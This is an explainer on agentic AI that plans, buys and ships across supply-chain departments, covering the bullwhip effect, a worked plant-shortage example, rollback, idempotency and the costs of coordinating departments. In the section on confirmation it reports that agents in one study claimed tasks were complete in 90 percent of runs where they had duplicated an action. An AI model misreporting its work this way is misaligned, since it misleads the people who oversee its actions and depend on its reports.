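# Cross-functional agentic AI in supply chains: planning, procurement and logistics without a person starting each step

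## What is cross-functional agentic AI in a supply chain?

A supply chain is the set of firms and activities that turn materials into goods and bring them to a buyer. Within a company, three departments run most of the chain day to day. Planning decides how much of each product the company will need and when, procurement buys it, and logistics moves and stores it. Cross-functional agentic AI is software with authority to act in all three. It consists of one or more agents, which are AI systems, usually built on a large language model, that pursue a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through other software. If a supplier reports a two-week delay, such a system might work out which products will run short, order from a second supplier and book faster freight without a person starting each step.

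Most AI in supply chains is much narrower than this. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, observed that most uses of language models so far apply a single model to a single task, such as forecasting demand or restocking. An agent confined to one department's work is a function agent. A cross-functional system makes decisions that different people with different targets used to make.

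### What the three functions decide

Planners use a demand forecast to set production and stock levels. In *SCOR DS*, the trade association ASCM's standard description of supply chain work, planning means determining requirements, finding out what resources are available and balancing the two. Procurement buyers choose the supplier, negotiate price and terms, and issue the purchase order. Logistics staff choose the carrier, the route and the warehouse, and decide whether a half-full truck leaves today or waits.

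Companies usually judge planners on forecast accuracy, stock levels and product availability. They judge buyers on the price paid against budget and on whether suppliers deliver on time, and logistics managers on freight cost and punctuality. These targets conflict in routine decisions. A buyer can win a discount by ordering six months' supply, but the order raises the stock level on which the planner is judged. A logistics manager can save on freight by holding a truck until it is full, but shelves may stay empty while it waits. Oliva and Watson, in *Cross-functional alignment in supply chain planning*, trace conflicts over expectations, preferences and priorities to departments specialising in their own parts of the planning.

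Companies manage the conflict partly through sales and operations planning meetings, typically monthly, where sales, finance and operations agree on one set of numbers. Between meetings, the work goes through the ERP (enterprise resource planning) system, the company's record of stock, orders, suppliers and payments. A planning run compares the forecast with stock and open orders and creates a request to buy. A buyer turns the request into a purchase order and sends it to the supplier, who confirms a date. Logistics books transport for that date, the warehouse records the arrival, and the accounts department pays the invoice.

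Each handover costs money because a person has to pick up the record and act on it. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) reports Procter & Gamble's estimate that each invoice to its customers cost between $35 and $75 to process, because so many steps were manual. Expensive handovers give companies a reason to order rarely and in bulk.

### What starts an action, and who chooses it

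Software has placed orders without human help for decades, so "automatic" is too broad to describe what is new about agentic AI. A more useful description covers what triggers each action and who chooses it.

| Kind of automation | What starts an action | Who chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reorder rule | Stock falls to a set level, or a set day arrives | People, in advance, when they chose the formula |
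| Optimiser that recommends | A scheduled run, or a planner | Software proposes and a person accepts, changes or rejects |
| Assistant that acts when asked | A person's request | The person picks the task, the software picks the steps |
| Agent with a standing goal | A change in the data, or the agent's own regular check | The agent, within limits that people set |

An agent and a fixed reorder rule can both run without a person starting them, but an agent can choose from more actions and use more kinds of information. When stock runs low, a reorder rule can only buy more of the same item, in the quantity its formula gives. An agent facing the same shortage might buy, speed up an order already on its way, move stock from another warehouse, or wait. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) point out in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* that a conventional rule can use only numerical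 information, while a language-model agent can take in a written warning and decide how far to change its order.

Real products can be hard to place in these categories. *Will bots take over the supply chain?* (Xu, Mak and Brintrup, 2021) describes a prototype from the software company SAP that estimated the probability of running out of an item and sent a restocking signal once that probability passed a threshold. SAP called the prototype's components agents, but by the test in the table they are close to a reorder rule that uses a prediction instead of a stock count.

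"Without human initiation of each step" means that a person no longer has to spot the shortage, open a case, pass the request to a buyer and ask logistics for a truck. Someone still writes the goal, decides which suppliers the system may use, grants it access to the ERP system and sets how much it may spend. Together these make up the system's mandate, which defines what it may do without asking. Some of the limits are guardrails, such as a spending cap in the payment software that blocks an order regardless of what the agent has decided. People may also approve a whole campaign of actions at once or handle the exceptions that fall outside the mandate, and the supplier still has to agree to sell.

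### Lead time, inventory position and the order-up-to policy

Ordering is hard mainly because of lead time, the time between placing an order and receiving the goods. During that time, a manager has to account for stock that has not arrived. The standard measure is the inventory position, which is stock on hand plus goods on order, minus unfilled customer orders. An order-up-to policy orders enough to bring that position back to a fixed target.

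Joo and colleagues use a simulated chain in which customers buy an average of 4 units a day and goods reach the retailer four days after it orders them. The retailer should expect to sell 16 units while it waits. A search over simulated demand found that adding a safety stock of 4 units was cheapest, so the target is 20. Suppose the retailer has 5 units on the shelf, no unfilled orders and 12 units on the way. Its inventory position is 17, so it orders 3. If it ignored the 12 units on the way, it would order 15, and it would make much the same mistake the next day because the shelf would still look nearly empty.

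With a fixed target, each order replaces what customers have just bought, so the retailer's orders to its supplier vary exactly as much as customer demand. In practice, the orders suppliers receive usually vary more than customer demand does.

### The bullwhip effect

In the 1990s, executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that shops sold Pampers nappies at a fairly even rate, but distributors' orders varied surprisingly widely, and the company's own orders for materials varied even more. They used the term "bullwhip effect" for the way swings in orders grow as they pass from the retailer up to the factory. These swings cost the factory money through overtime, idle weeks, spare stock and rushed freight.

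Lee and colleagues argued that sensible decisions by managers produce the bullwhip effect, and they gave four causes. The first is forecast updating. A manager who sees a large order raises the forecast of future demand and orders extra, and the supplier then does the same with the enlarged order. The second is batching, which results from monthly planning runs and lower freight prices for full trucks. The supplier gets one large order a month and nothing in between. The third is price changes, because buyers stock up during a promotion and stop buying afterwards. By one estimate, about 80 percent of transactions between manufacturers and distributors in the grocery trade involved buying ahead of need. The fourth is rationing. When Hewlett-Packard could not make enough LaserJet III printers and rationed them, resellers inflated their orders to get a bigger allocation, then cancelled many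 of them once supply recovered. The company lost millions of dollars on surplus stock and unneeded capacity.

Batching and buying ahead both begin with a department doing its job well by its own measure. Logistics batches orders to fill trucks, and procurement buys ahead to get discounts.

Forecast updating is the cause that lends itself best to mathematics. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, studied a retailer that follows an order-up-to policy but recalculates the target every period from the average of the last p periods of demand. Let L be the delay, counted so that an order placed at the end of period t arrives at the start of period t + L. If demand in one period is independent of demand in the next, then

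Var(orders) / Var(demand) ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

For L = 2 and p = 4, this gives 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the variance of the retailer's orders is at least 2.5 times the variance of its customers' demand.

The extra comes from the retailer adjusting its target as the average changes. Suppose demand in one period is 4 units above normal. The four-period average rises by 1, and since the target has to cover two periods, it rises by 2. The retailer therefore orders 6 extra units, 4 to replace what it sold and 2 to reach the higher target. Four periods later the spike drops out of the average, the target falls back, and the order is 2 units below normal. Each unit of unexpected demand moves one order by 1.5 and a later one by −0.5, and the squares of those two numbers add up to 2.5. Averaging over more periods reduces this effect. With p = 20 the bound is only 1.22, though the forecast then reacts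 slowly when demand really has changed.

The derivation assumes that the retailer can return surplus goods free of charge. This is unrealistic, but *The Bullwhip Effect*, a chapter by Chen, Drezner and colleagues that sets out the proof, reports simulations in which it made little difference. The chapter also states that there is no bullwhip if the retailer never updates its target, which is the condition that matters most for anyone automating orders.

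Simchi-Levi's MIT lecture *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* shows that the bounds multiply along a longer chain when every firm forecasts from the orders it receives. With the same delay and averaging window at each stage, 2.5 becomes 6.25 after two stages and about 15.6 after three. If every firm works from the retailer's forecast instead, the delays add up inside the formula, and the ratio is 5 after two stages and 8.5 after three. Sharing demand data therefore reduces the bullwhip a lot, but a considerable one remains.

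### The beer game

Researchers use the beer game, a classroom exercise developed at MIT, to watch people produce the effect. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship what they can and then make one decision, how much to order from the next firm up. Orders and beer both take time to travel, so a player who orders today waits about four weeks at best. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers want. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, a case owed to a customer costs $1, and the team tries to keep its total cost low.

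In the working paper *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, which became a journal article in 1989, Sterman (1987) analysed 11 teams, 44 players in all, after discarding games with bookkeeping errors. The players included students and senior executives. Customer demand changed only once, rising from four cases a week to eight in week 5, yet factory orders climbed to an average peak of 32 cases. Teams spent on average ten times as much as a simulated benchmark that used a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and no more information than the players had.

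Sterman then fitted an ordering rule to each player's decisions to find out what went wrong. On average, the players took account of only 34 percent of the goods they had on order. He compared this to a hungry diner who keeps ordering dinners until the first one arrives. Most players blamed the swings on outside events, although customer demand had changed only once.

This looks like a different explanation from the one Lee and colleagues gave. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, ran the experiment that separates the two. They removed all four of Lee and colleagues' causes. Prices stayed constant, the factory had unlimited capacity, small orders carried no penalty, and a notice at the front of the room showed that demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8. Theory predicts no bullwhip under these conditions, yet the variance of orders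 rose in 82 percent of the links between one player and the next. Players cut their order by about 0.24 of a case for each extra case in stock, but by only 0.03 for each extra case on order. All 44 players gave goods on order less weight than goods in hand.

Five teams of logistics professionals had similar results in an informal, unpaid version, with variance rising in 75 percent of links. In a second experiment, Croson and Donohue let all players see everyone's stock. The share of links where variance rose fell from 82 to 69 percent, and most of the benefit went to the distributor and the factory. The extra data helped players prepare for swings in each other's orders, but 42 of 44 still undercounted what they had on order.

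So there seem to be two problems that call for different remedies. A company can address the causes that Lee and colleagues identified by sharing data, ordering more often and stopping promotions. The undercounting is a flaw in judgement, which a plain order-up-to formula avoids because it includes every unit on order. However, Joo and colleagues cite earlier work in which language-model agents also failed to count goods on order in full. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues put such agents in all four seats of the beer game and found enough variation between repeated runs to coin the term "agent bullwhip" for it.

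### Earlier attempts to automate supply chains with agents

The idea of running a supply chain with software agents is more than twenty years old. Xu and colleagues reviewed 132 papers published between 1993 and 2020, with interest building from the early 2000s. The typical design had many small programs that negotiated with each other. In the contract net protocol, for example, one agent announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the first agent awards the job. One proposed system linked agents to sensors on aircraft parts. When a part showed signs of wear, its agent would negotiate with suppliers' agents to find a replacement and schedule the repair, which is close to a standing goal in the modern sense.

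In most designs, each agent represented a company. Designs for a single firm tended to divide the work by function instead, with separate agents for forecasting, production scheduling and logistics. There was plenty of research on choosing suppliers and allocating orders, but only three of the studies automated delivery or returns.

Few companies adopted these systems. Xu and colleagues cite immature technology, poor interoperability with companies' existing information systems and a lack of trust in AI. They also list high deployment costs, missing standards and doubts about scale, drawing on earlier surveys. Researchers contributed to the problem by building bespoke systems with no common benchmark for comparing them.

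In *Helicase*, a paper on using language-model agents to map supply chains from public sources, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) summarise that review as four barriers, though Xu and colleagues do not set it out that way. Agents' logic was expensive to write and debug, systems did not grow beyond toy examples, coordination between agents broke down easily, and rule-based agents could not handle situations their developers had not foreseen. Long, Zhao and colleagues say language models address all four.

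That argument is convincing about reducing the effort of writing logic and about handling unforeseen events. A language model has broad general knowledge and takes instructions in ordinary prose, so nobody has to write a rule for every kind of delay. The gain in coordination is probably smaller. Agents that exchange plain sentences no longer need a rigid message format, but the beer game's players were all fluent speakers working from the same rules, and those who could see each other's stock still amplified the swings in orders. The claim about scale rests on early applications to negotiation and logistics, which are weak evidence for a system meant to run a whole company's buying. Interoperability gets easier when an agent can use ordinary software tools, but a company still has to connect it to the ERP system and decide what it may change there.

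Trust may have become harder to earn. Long, Zhao and colleagues themselves caution that language-model agents inherit managers' biases and can make confidently wrong decisions unless something checks them. Xu and colleagues found no research in the older literature on how agent-based supply chains should handle errors.

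## How does the system get from a warning signal to placed orders and booked freight?

A hypothetical plant uses 500 of a certain part every day and has 3,000 in stock on the morning of day 1. That morning, the supplier emails to say that a shipment of 5,000 due on day 5 will arrive on day 15. The stock will run out at the end of day 6, leaving the plant 4,000 parts short over the eight days from day 7 to day 14.

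A cross-functional system has to detect the delay, decide what to do about it and carry out the decision, which takes nine steps. In a sensible design, a fixed rule alone calculates the shortage, and a language model shares each of the other eight steps with either a fixed rule or a solver (a program that finds the best answer to a mathematical problem).

| Step | Language model | Fixed rule or solver | Data needed |
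|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the delay | Reads the email and extracts the new date | Flags a missed date or tracking event | Supplier emails, shipment tracking |
| Match it to orders and stock | Works out which order a vague message refers to | Follows order numbers and planning links | Purchase, production and sales orders |
| Compute the shortage | Nothing | Projects stock day by day | Stock, daily use, arrival dates |
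| Generate options | Asks suppliers what they can offer, suggests unusual responses | Lists approved suppliers, routes and stock elsewhere | Supplier and carrier lists |
| Check constraints | Reads conditions written in contracts | Tests dates, quantities, capacity and spending limits | Minimum orders, capacities, the mandate |
| Choose | Explains the choice | Finds the cheapest workable combination | Prices, cost of a stopped line |
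| Write to company systems | Drafts messages to suppliers and carriers | Checks every field and blocks duplicates | Access to ERP and carrier systems |
| Watch for confirmation | Reads the replies | Compares them with what the company ordered | Confirmations, booking numbers, receipts |
| Revise | Interprets new information | Recalculates around existing commitments | Cancellation terms and all of the above |

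### From an email to a shortage of 4,000 parts

Suppliers report delays in ordinary prose, sometimes several in one message, so a language model is well suited to reading their emails. Microsoft's Dynamics 365 software has a Procurement Agent, available in preview, that sorts supplier emails into confirmations, change requests and everything else. It leaves an email for a person if the intent is unclear, according to Microsoft's *Explain the capabilities of the Supplier Communications Agent*. When a supplier delays a whole order, the software applies the delay to every line except any that is running even later.

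The software then follows links in the company's records to find what the delay affects. Some of these links come from planning runs, which assign each incoming supply to the demand it should cover, and others are explicit reservations. Microsoft says the software checks sales orders, production orders, transfers between sites and stock levels, among other things. The purchaser sees "has impact" or "no impact" with a written summary, and decides whether to accept the supplier's change. Microsoft's *From intelligence to impact* (2026) illustrates the product with a similar delayed component.

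Computing the shortage is arithmetic and needs no language model. Let A(t) be the number of parts that have arrived by the end of day t. The projected stock is then

S(t) = 3,000 + A(t) − 500t

If the shipment had arrived on day 5, S(6) would have been 5,000. With the new date, S(6) is 0, S(7) is −500 and S(14) is −4,000, and the late shipment raises S(15) to 500. The lowest value shows how many parts are missing, and the first day below zero is the deadline for the first delivery. If the stock record is wrong, both the quantity and the deadline will be wrong.

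The system has to project stock by date to find the gap, because a plain order-up-to policy would not react to this delay. The inventory position is 8,000 both before and after the email, since the 5,000 parts are on order either way.

### Choosing a response

The plant could ask the original supplier to fly part of the shipment, borrow parts from another plant, buy from a second supplier, make something else for a few days, or stop the line and wait. Each option has conditions. For example, the second supplier needs approval for this part and may have a minimum order, and flying parts in only helps if they arrive before the stock runs out.

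A solver can treat the choice as one problem. It picks a quantity from each source and a mode of transport, and minimises the total cost of parts, freight and lost production, on the condition that S(t) never falls below zero while the line is using the part. Suppose it arrives at this plan:

- On day 7 the line makes a different product that does not need the part, and catches up with an extra shift after day 15. The shortage falls to 3,500.
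- The company buys 3,500 parts from a second supplier.
- A plane brings 1,000 of them by the evening of day 7, for use on days 8 and 9.
- A truck brings the other 2,500 by the evening of day 9, for days 10 to 14.

The plan draws on all three departments. Unlike a real plan, it leaves no margin for delay, so a truck arriving one day late would stop the line on day 10. The next section compares plans like this with what the departments would do separately.

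A language model could write a plan like this unaided, and it would probably read well, but the evidence on whether the plan would be any good is mixed. Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, compared two ways of setting an inventory policy from a conversation with a simulated small-business manager. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did everything in the first, while in the second a language model only collected the facts and explained the result, and a solver computed the policy. Using the solver cut inventory costs by 32.1 percent. Giving GPT-4o the correct facts did not significantly improve its results, so its weakness was in the calculation. The cost gap between the two methods widened with longer lead times.

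Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found a result more favourable to the language model. They ran 1,320 single-product ordering problems with Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, and scored each method on normalised profit. A standard ordering formula scored 0.445 and the model alone scored 0.494. Using the model to estimate demand and the formula to set the order scored 0.501. The best method, at 0.538, gave the model the formula's recommendation and let the model overrule it.

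These results are more consistent than they first appear. Baek and colleagues used a simple formula that assumed demand would continue as before, so the model had an advantage whenever demand shifted or an order went missing. The model was worse at tracking goods on order, and it sometimes mistook random variation for a real change in demand. The formula did well when lead times were long and fixed. A current model would very likely get the arithmetic in the plant example right, but a company that repeats such decisions thousands of times has good reason to have a program do the arithmetic and use the model to interpret the situation.

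The language model then has to turn the situation into a change in the solver's problem. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement at Microsoft's cloud business, where planners ask questions such as what it would cost to close a warehouse for a week. The language model writes a short piece of code that changes the existing mathematical model, and the solver computes a new plan. The deployment used GPT-4 and reached about 90 percent accuracy. In the plant example, the language model only has to change a 5 to a 15, but if it changes the wrong order, the solver will return an optimal plan for the wrong problem. The paper also reports that language models could build a mathematical model of a simple supply chain from scratch, but could not reliably do so for a complex industrial one.

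The Chinese online retailer JD.com uses software to generate the options as well. He, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *SPORD*, describe its NetSim platform, where a simulation discards routes that break business rules and calculates the cost and service level of the rest, and a solver then selects the best set. He, Pan and colleagues argue that without such a check, language models routinely propose plans that sound plausible but cannot work. NetSim designs networks and assigns products to warehouses over weeks or months, so it has far more time than a plant with six days of stock, but the same check works on a short list of suppliers and flights.

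### JD.com's planning agent

JD.com also uses a language-model agent for sales and replenishment planning. In an example from the agent's developers, a user asks for the computer department's November sales plan. The software retrieves the department's written procedure for making such plans, and a language model identifies the type of request. A task-planning agent turns the procedure into a to-do list: analyse the department's past sales, analyse the wider market and write the plan.

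A second agent works through the list. It writes a database query for two years of sales, page views and customer numbers, then writes Python code to look for trends. After each task, the planning agent reads the result and removes, reorders or adds tasks. The finished plan sets a target of about 120 million yuan, 15 percent above the previous period, and calls for a 150 percent increase in the promotion budget around the November holidays. The example includes no calculation linking that spending to the 15 percent increase. Once the plan is in use, a plan correction agent compares it with daily sales, looks for causes when the two diverge and sends staff recommended changes.

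JD.com tested the system on live replenishment decisions. Weekly time spent processing and analysing data fell by about 40 percent. The share of plans within 5 percent of the actual figure rose by 22 percent, though it is unclear whether that means percentage points. The stock fulfilment rate, a measure of how often goods are available, rose by 2 to 3 percent. These results are compared with earlier performance, so other changes at the company could explain part of the gain.

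The agent handles planning but does not negotiate with a second supplier or book a plane. Its developers leave using real-time outside information and coordinating several warehouses to future work. In the plant example, the agent might detect that sales had drifted from the plan and suggest a new target, but other software or people would handle the supplier's email and everything after the choice.

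### Why carrying out the plan is harder

A bad recommendation costs the company money only when someone acts on it, because acting creates commitments that are expensive to undo. Acting also depends on other firms, which respond on their own schedules. Language models also struggle with long procedures. In *SupChain-Bench*, Guan, Liu and Cao tested models on multi-step supply chain procedures and found substantial gaps in how reliably they carried them out. Some designs hand over to a person at this point. In *Flowr* (2026), a system for supermarket chains, an agent drafts the stock allocation for each shop and the truck schedule, and a person approves both before the warehouse gets its instructions.

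The plant's system has to make at least five changes: alter the production schedule for day 7, send the purchase order, book the plane, book the truck and accept the original supplier's new date. Some of these can succeed while others fail, because the plant, two suppliers, an airline and a trucking firm each keep their own records. If all the records were in a single database, software could group the changes so that either all of them happened or none did.

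If the second supplier confirms the order for 3,500 parts and the air booking then fails because the flight is full, the company has bought parts that it cannot get to the plant by day 8. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this familiar software problem with a trip on which the flight and hotel bookings succeed but the car booking fails. The paper's system logs every action and pairs each one with a compensating action that cancels or offsets it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". After a failure, it retries the action, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it runs the compensating actions for all the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

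After a partial failure, a supply chain system should run the solver again, treating the steps that succeeded as fixed and looking for the best way to complete the rest. Undoing everything makes sense for the trip if the traveller has no use for half of it, but at the plant it would be the worst response. Cancelling the purchase, the truck and the production change would stop the line for all eight days, while keeping the truck and the production change limits the stoppage to days 8 and 9.

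It should also keep the log, because language models do not reliably undo earlier steps when a later one fails. In the hardest test that Perera and colleagues ran, an agent had to book three flights. The third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. A plain agent failed in all three runs, as did an agent with written instructions on recovery. The logging system succeeded in two of three runs, but with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, it failed in all three. Three runs are too few to rank the methods, but none seems reliable enough to cancel purchase orders unsupervised.

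Perera and colleagues also tested the framework from *SagaLLM* (2025), which saves the inputs and outputs of each step so that it can reverse one failed step or a whole workflow. They had to repair its published code first. In a scheduling task where machines broke down permanently and the number of attempts was unlimited, the framework kept making new plans and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions to undo earlier steps. In a purchasing system, many of those actions would be messages to suppliers.

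### When the system does not know whether it has ordered

Suppose the system sends the purchase order and the connection times out. The order may never have arrived, it may have gone through with only the reply lost, or it may still be waiting in a queue. The plant could end up with 7,000 parts if the system sends the order again, or none if it doesn't.

The obvious precaution is to check the records before trying again. Li (2026) tested this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* with nine language models and six simulated services, including billing, email and databases. When the action had gone through and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5 percent of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56 percent of runs. They found no record of the action and sent the request again, and then the first request also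 took effect.

Li proves that more careful checking cannot solve this. An agent that always completes the task when the first request is lost must at some point send a second one. If the first request was only delayed past that point, the agent's records up to then are the same as if it had been lost, so the agent sends the second request anyway and both go through.

Waiting helps only if someone knows the longest possible delay. Waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99 percent of runs when the delay was fixed at 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84 percent of runs.

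The better remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to an intended action. The receiving system carries out the action once and ignores repeats with the same label. When Li's services accepted keys for every action, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second. Ordinary software could prevent both errors by attaching the key itself. A purchase order number can serve the same purpose if the supplier's system rejects a number it has already received. An order emailed to a sales office lacks this protection unless someone there spots the repeat.

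Li also found that models repeated actions in 13 percent of runs when they had no record to check, compared with about 30 percent when they had one. Without a record, the stronger models usually asked the simulated human operator.

After a timeout, an agent can do more than decide whether to resend the order. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, also let it continue with other parts of the task, compensate for a step or hand over to a person. They gave two language models 58 interrupted tasks, with a safety check on every action. The models brought 30 tasks to a verified finish when a planning program advised them on what to do next, but only 9 when they had the same evidence without the advice. But the planning program had a complete list of the ways each service could behave, including possible delays,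 and a company would have to compile that list for its own suppliers and carriers.

### What the plant can undo, and until when

The cost of changing course rises at a different time for each action. With invented but ordinary terms, the plant's position looks like this:

| Action | Free to undo until | After that |
|---|---|---|
| Production change on day 7 | Day 5, when staff set out the other product's materials | Half a shift of extra work, and no way back once day 7 starts |
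| Purchase of 3,500 parts | Day 2, when the supplier confirms | 20 percent of the price until the parts leave on day 6, then the plant keeps them or pays to return them |
| Air freight for 1,000 parts | Day 5 | The full freight charge |
| Truck for 2,500 parts | Day 5 | A fixed fee until it leaves on day 6, then the cost of the return journey |
| Accepting the late shipment's new date | The original supplier receives the message | No charge, but the supplier may refuse to bring the date forward again |

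Given these terms, the system should reserve the flight and the truck first, because it can cancel both free of charge until day 5, and send the purchase order only once both are reserved. If the flight is full, the company won't yet owe the second supplier anything.

The system also has to cancel steps in the right order. Zhu and colleagues do not allow a step to be reversed while another that depends on it is still in place or pending, so the system would have to release the truck before cancelling the parts it was going to collect. Each cancellation is also a new request that can fail or time out. Perera and colleagues' system treats an action with no known compensating action as having no lasting effects, which is dangerous if the truck has already left.

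After day 6 the company can only offset the purchase. It could reduce its next regular order by 3,500 parts to bring stock back to the usual level, but it will still have paid the second supplier's price. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that reversing one agent's actions may need coordination with others that were acting at the same time. If a planning agent has already reduced the regular order and a buying agent then cancels the purchase, the plant will face a second shortage of 3,500 parts unless one of them restores the regular order.

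### Confirmation and revision

The system cannot rely on an agent's account of what it has done. Li's agents reported the task as complete in 90 percent of the runs where they had duplicated an action. Confirmation has to come from whoever handles the order or the goods, through an order acknowledgement from the supplier, a booking number from the airline, a scan when the truck leaves and a receipt at the warehouse. A language model can read a reply in which the supplier agrees to 3,000 parts instead of 3,500, and a fixed rule can compare that number with the order. Another rule should raise an alarm if no confirmation has arrived by the end of day 2, while the plant still has time to find another source.

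The system also has to revise the plan when new information arrives. Suppose the original supplier writes again on day 4 to say that the shipment will now arrive on day 12. The truck's load then only has to cover days 10 and 11, so 1,500 of its 2,500 parts are no longer needed. Cancelling them costs 20 percent of their price, while keeping them means storing three days' supply until the company uses it up by placing a smaller regular order. A solver can compare the two options in moments, provided that it treats the purchase as a commitment instead of planning as if nothing had been ordered.

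Software that recalculates this easily can do so too often. Every revision reaches the second supplier as a changed order, and frequent revisions would pass on swings much as a constantly updated forecast does. A simple safeguard is to leave a confirmed order alone unless changing it saves more than a set amount.

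## What changes when planning, procurement and logistics are decided together?

A system that decides for all three departments at once can choose combinations that no department would choose alone. The delayed shipment shows what that can be worth. The plant is still 4,000 parts short from day 7 to day 14, but its options are now simpler, and all the prices are invented:

- A stopped line costs $40,000 a day.
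- The original supplier can fly in part of the late shipment in time for day 7, for $6 a part in freight.
- A second supplier charges $3 a part more than the usual price and delivers on the morning of day 9.
- Running another product on days 7 and 8 costs $5,000.

| Who acts | What they do | Extra cost | Parts left after day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The line stops for eight days | $320,000 | 0 |
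| Procurement alone | Buys 3,000 parts, and the line stops on days 7 and 8 | $89,000 | 0 |
| Logistics and procurement, separately | Fly in 4,000 parts and buy 3,000 more | $33,000 | 3,000 |
| Logistics alone | Flies in 4,000 parts | $24,000 | 0 |
| Logistics and procurement, each knowing the other's plan | Fly in 1,000 parts and buy 3,000 | $15,000 | 0 |
| All three together | Run another product on days 7 and 8 and buy 3,000 parts | $14,000 | 0 |

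Logistics staff treat the problem as slow transport and fly in everything the plant needs, while buyers treat it as a missing supplier and order enough for days 9 to 14. If neither department knows what the other has done, the company covers those six days twice. Any plan that uses the second supplier leaves extra stock once the original 5,000 parts arrive, but without coordination the company buys those extra parts unnecessarily.

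Most of the saving in this example comes from avoiding the duplicate purchase. A phone call between a buyer and a logistics manager would cut the bill from $33,000 to $15,000, and also considering the production schedule would save only another $1,000. With other prices the schedule could matter far more, but a company should find out how much of its loss comes from departments not talking before it pays for a system that decides everything jointly.

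### Why good departmental decisions do not add up

Let a be the number of parts flown in, b the number bought from the second supplier, and d the number of days the line stops. Let r be 1 if the plant runs another product on days 7 and 8, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Extra cost = 6a + 3b + 5,000r + 40,000d

Logistics controls a, procurement controls b and planning controls r, but d depends on all three.

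Suppose logistics has arranged to fly in 4,000 parts. If procurement also bought 3,000 parts, the company's cost would rise by $9,000. If planning changed the schedule instead, it would rise by $5,000. If logistics flew in 500 fewer parts, the company would save $3,000 in freight but the line would stop for a day. So no department can reduce the company's cost by changing only its own decision, even if that is its only goal. Cutting the cost from $24,000 to $14,000 requires all three departments to change their decisions together.

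Departmental targets make this worse. If each function minimises only the costs in its own budget, nobody pays for a flight, a more expensive supplier or a schedule change, and the company loses $320,000. The best choice for each function may not be the best for the company, because it changes costs elsewhere. Language-model agents can have the same problem. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues found that agents trained only on their own costs did not arrive at a stable policy for the whole chain.

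### Who sets the price of a late order?

Departments often know what the others want but disagree about what matters most. Sales staff want every order to leave on time, while finance staff want less money tied up in stock. Putting both sets of data into one system doesn't settle that disagreement. Somebody still has to decide how many dollars of stock it is worth holding to prevent a late order.

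The $14,000 plan depends on this judgement. Customers for the plant's usual product may have to wait two days, and the $5,000 doesn't account for the inconvenience to them. If the delay costs the company more than $1,000 in goodwill or penalties, flying in 1,000 parts becomes the better choice. A sales director and a plant manager with the same figures could still disagree about whether the delay would cost that much.

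Researchers who build supply chain simulations also have to pick such prices, and their choices differ widely. In the beer game used in *EnterpriseBench* (2026), an unfilled order costs twice as much per period as a unit in stock. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), which simulates a warehouse with ten shops, a lost sale costs 20 times as much as a unit in stock (60 versus 3).

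The simplest textbook model of stock shows how much this matters. If p is the penalty for being one unit short and h is the cost of having one unit left over, the cheapest stock level covers all demand with probability

p / (p + h)

That is 67 percent at two to one and 95 percent at twenty to one. If demand follows a normal distribution, the second ratio requires nearly four times as much safety stock as the first. Both simulations are more complicated than this, and a lost sale is not the same as a late one, but a higher ratio still requires more stock.

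A solver cannot run without these prices, so a joint system built around one has them written down, where the finance director can read them and object. A language model told to "balance cost and service" can run without them. It will still trade cost against service, but the company can only learn the rate by studying its decisions. When departments argued in a monthly planning meeting, everyone at least knew they disagreed. A joint system can remove that meeting and leave the weighting to whoever wrote the instructions.

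In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which one language model bought goods from another. They told each agent how quickly a deal lost value with delay. The experimental settings explained part of the variation in how the two sides split the gains, and this patience setting accounted for 90 percent of that part.

The buyers' share of the gains also depended on the model. When the same company's models played both sides, with the same prompt, buyers took an average of 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. These negotiations were between separate firms, but if agents for departments within one company bargained over who pays for a flight, changing the model might move money between budgets without anyone deciding that it should.

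### Three ways to organise the decision

A company can give one agent all the tools, have an orchestrator coordinate separate agents for each function, or let those agents negotiate with each other.

| Design | Information needed | Delay | Single point of failure | How conflicts are settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the tools | Data, rules and prices from all three functions in one place | No waiting for other agents, but one agent does all the work | The agent | The agent weighs them, following its instructions |
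| Orchestrator over function agents | Options and costs from each function | The orchestrator waits for the slowest reply | The orchestrator | The orchestrator applies a rule, a solver or its own judgement |
| Function agents that negotiate | Each function's own data, plus messages from the others | Several rounds of messages | None in charge, but one silent agent can block a joint plan | The agents bargain, and a rule or a person breaks a deadlock |

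*ERPBench* (2026) simulates a company in which a single agent sets prices, production, purchases, marketing and finance for 12 products and submits all these decisions as one structured instruction. Such an agent can consider how today's purchase affects next month's production and cash. It also holds every department's permissions, so the company loses the check that came from having different people handle the purchase and the shipment.

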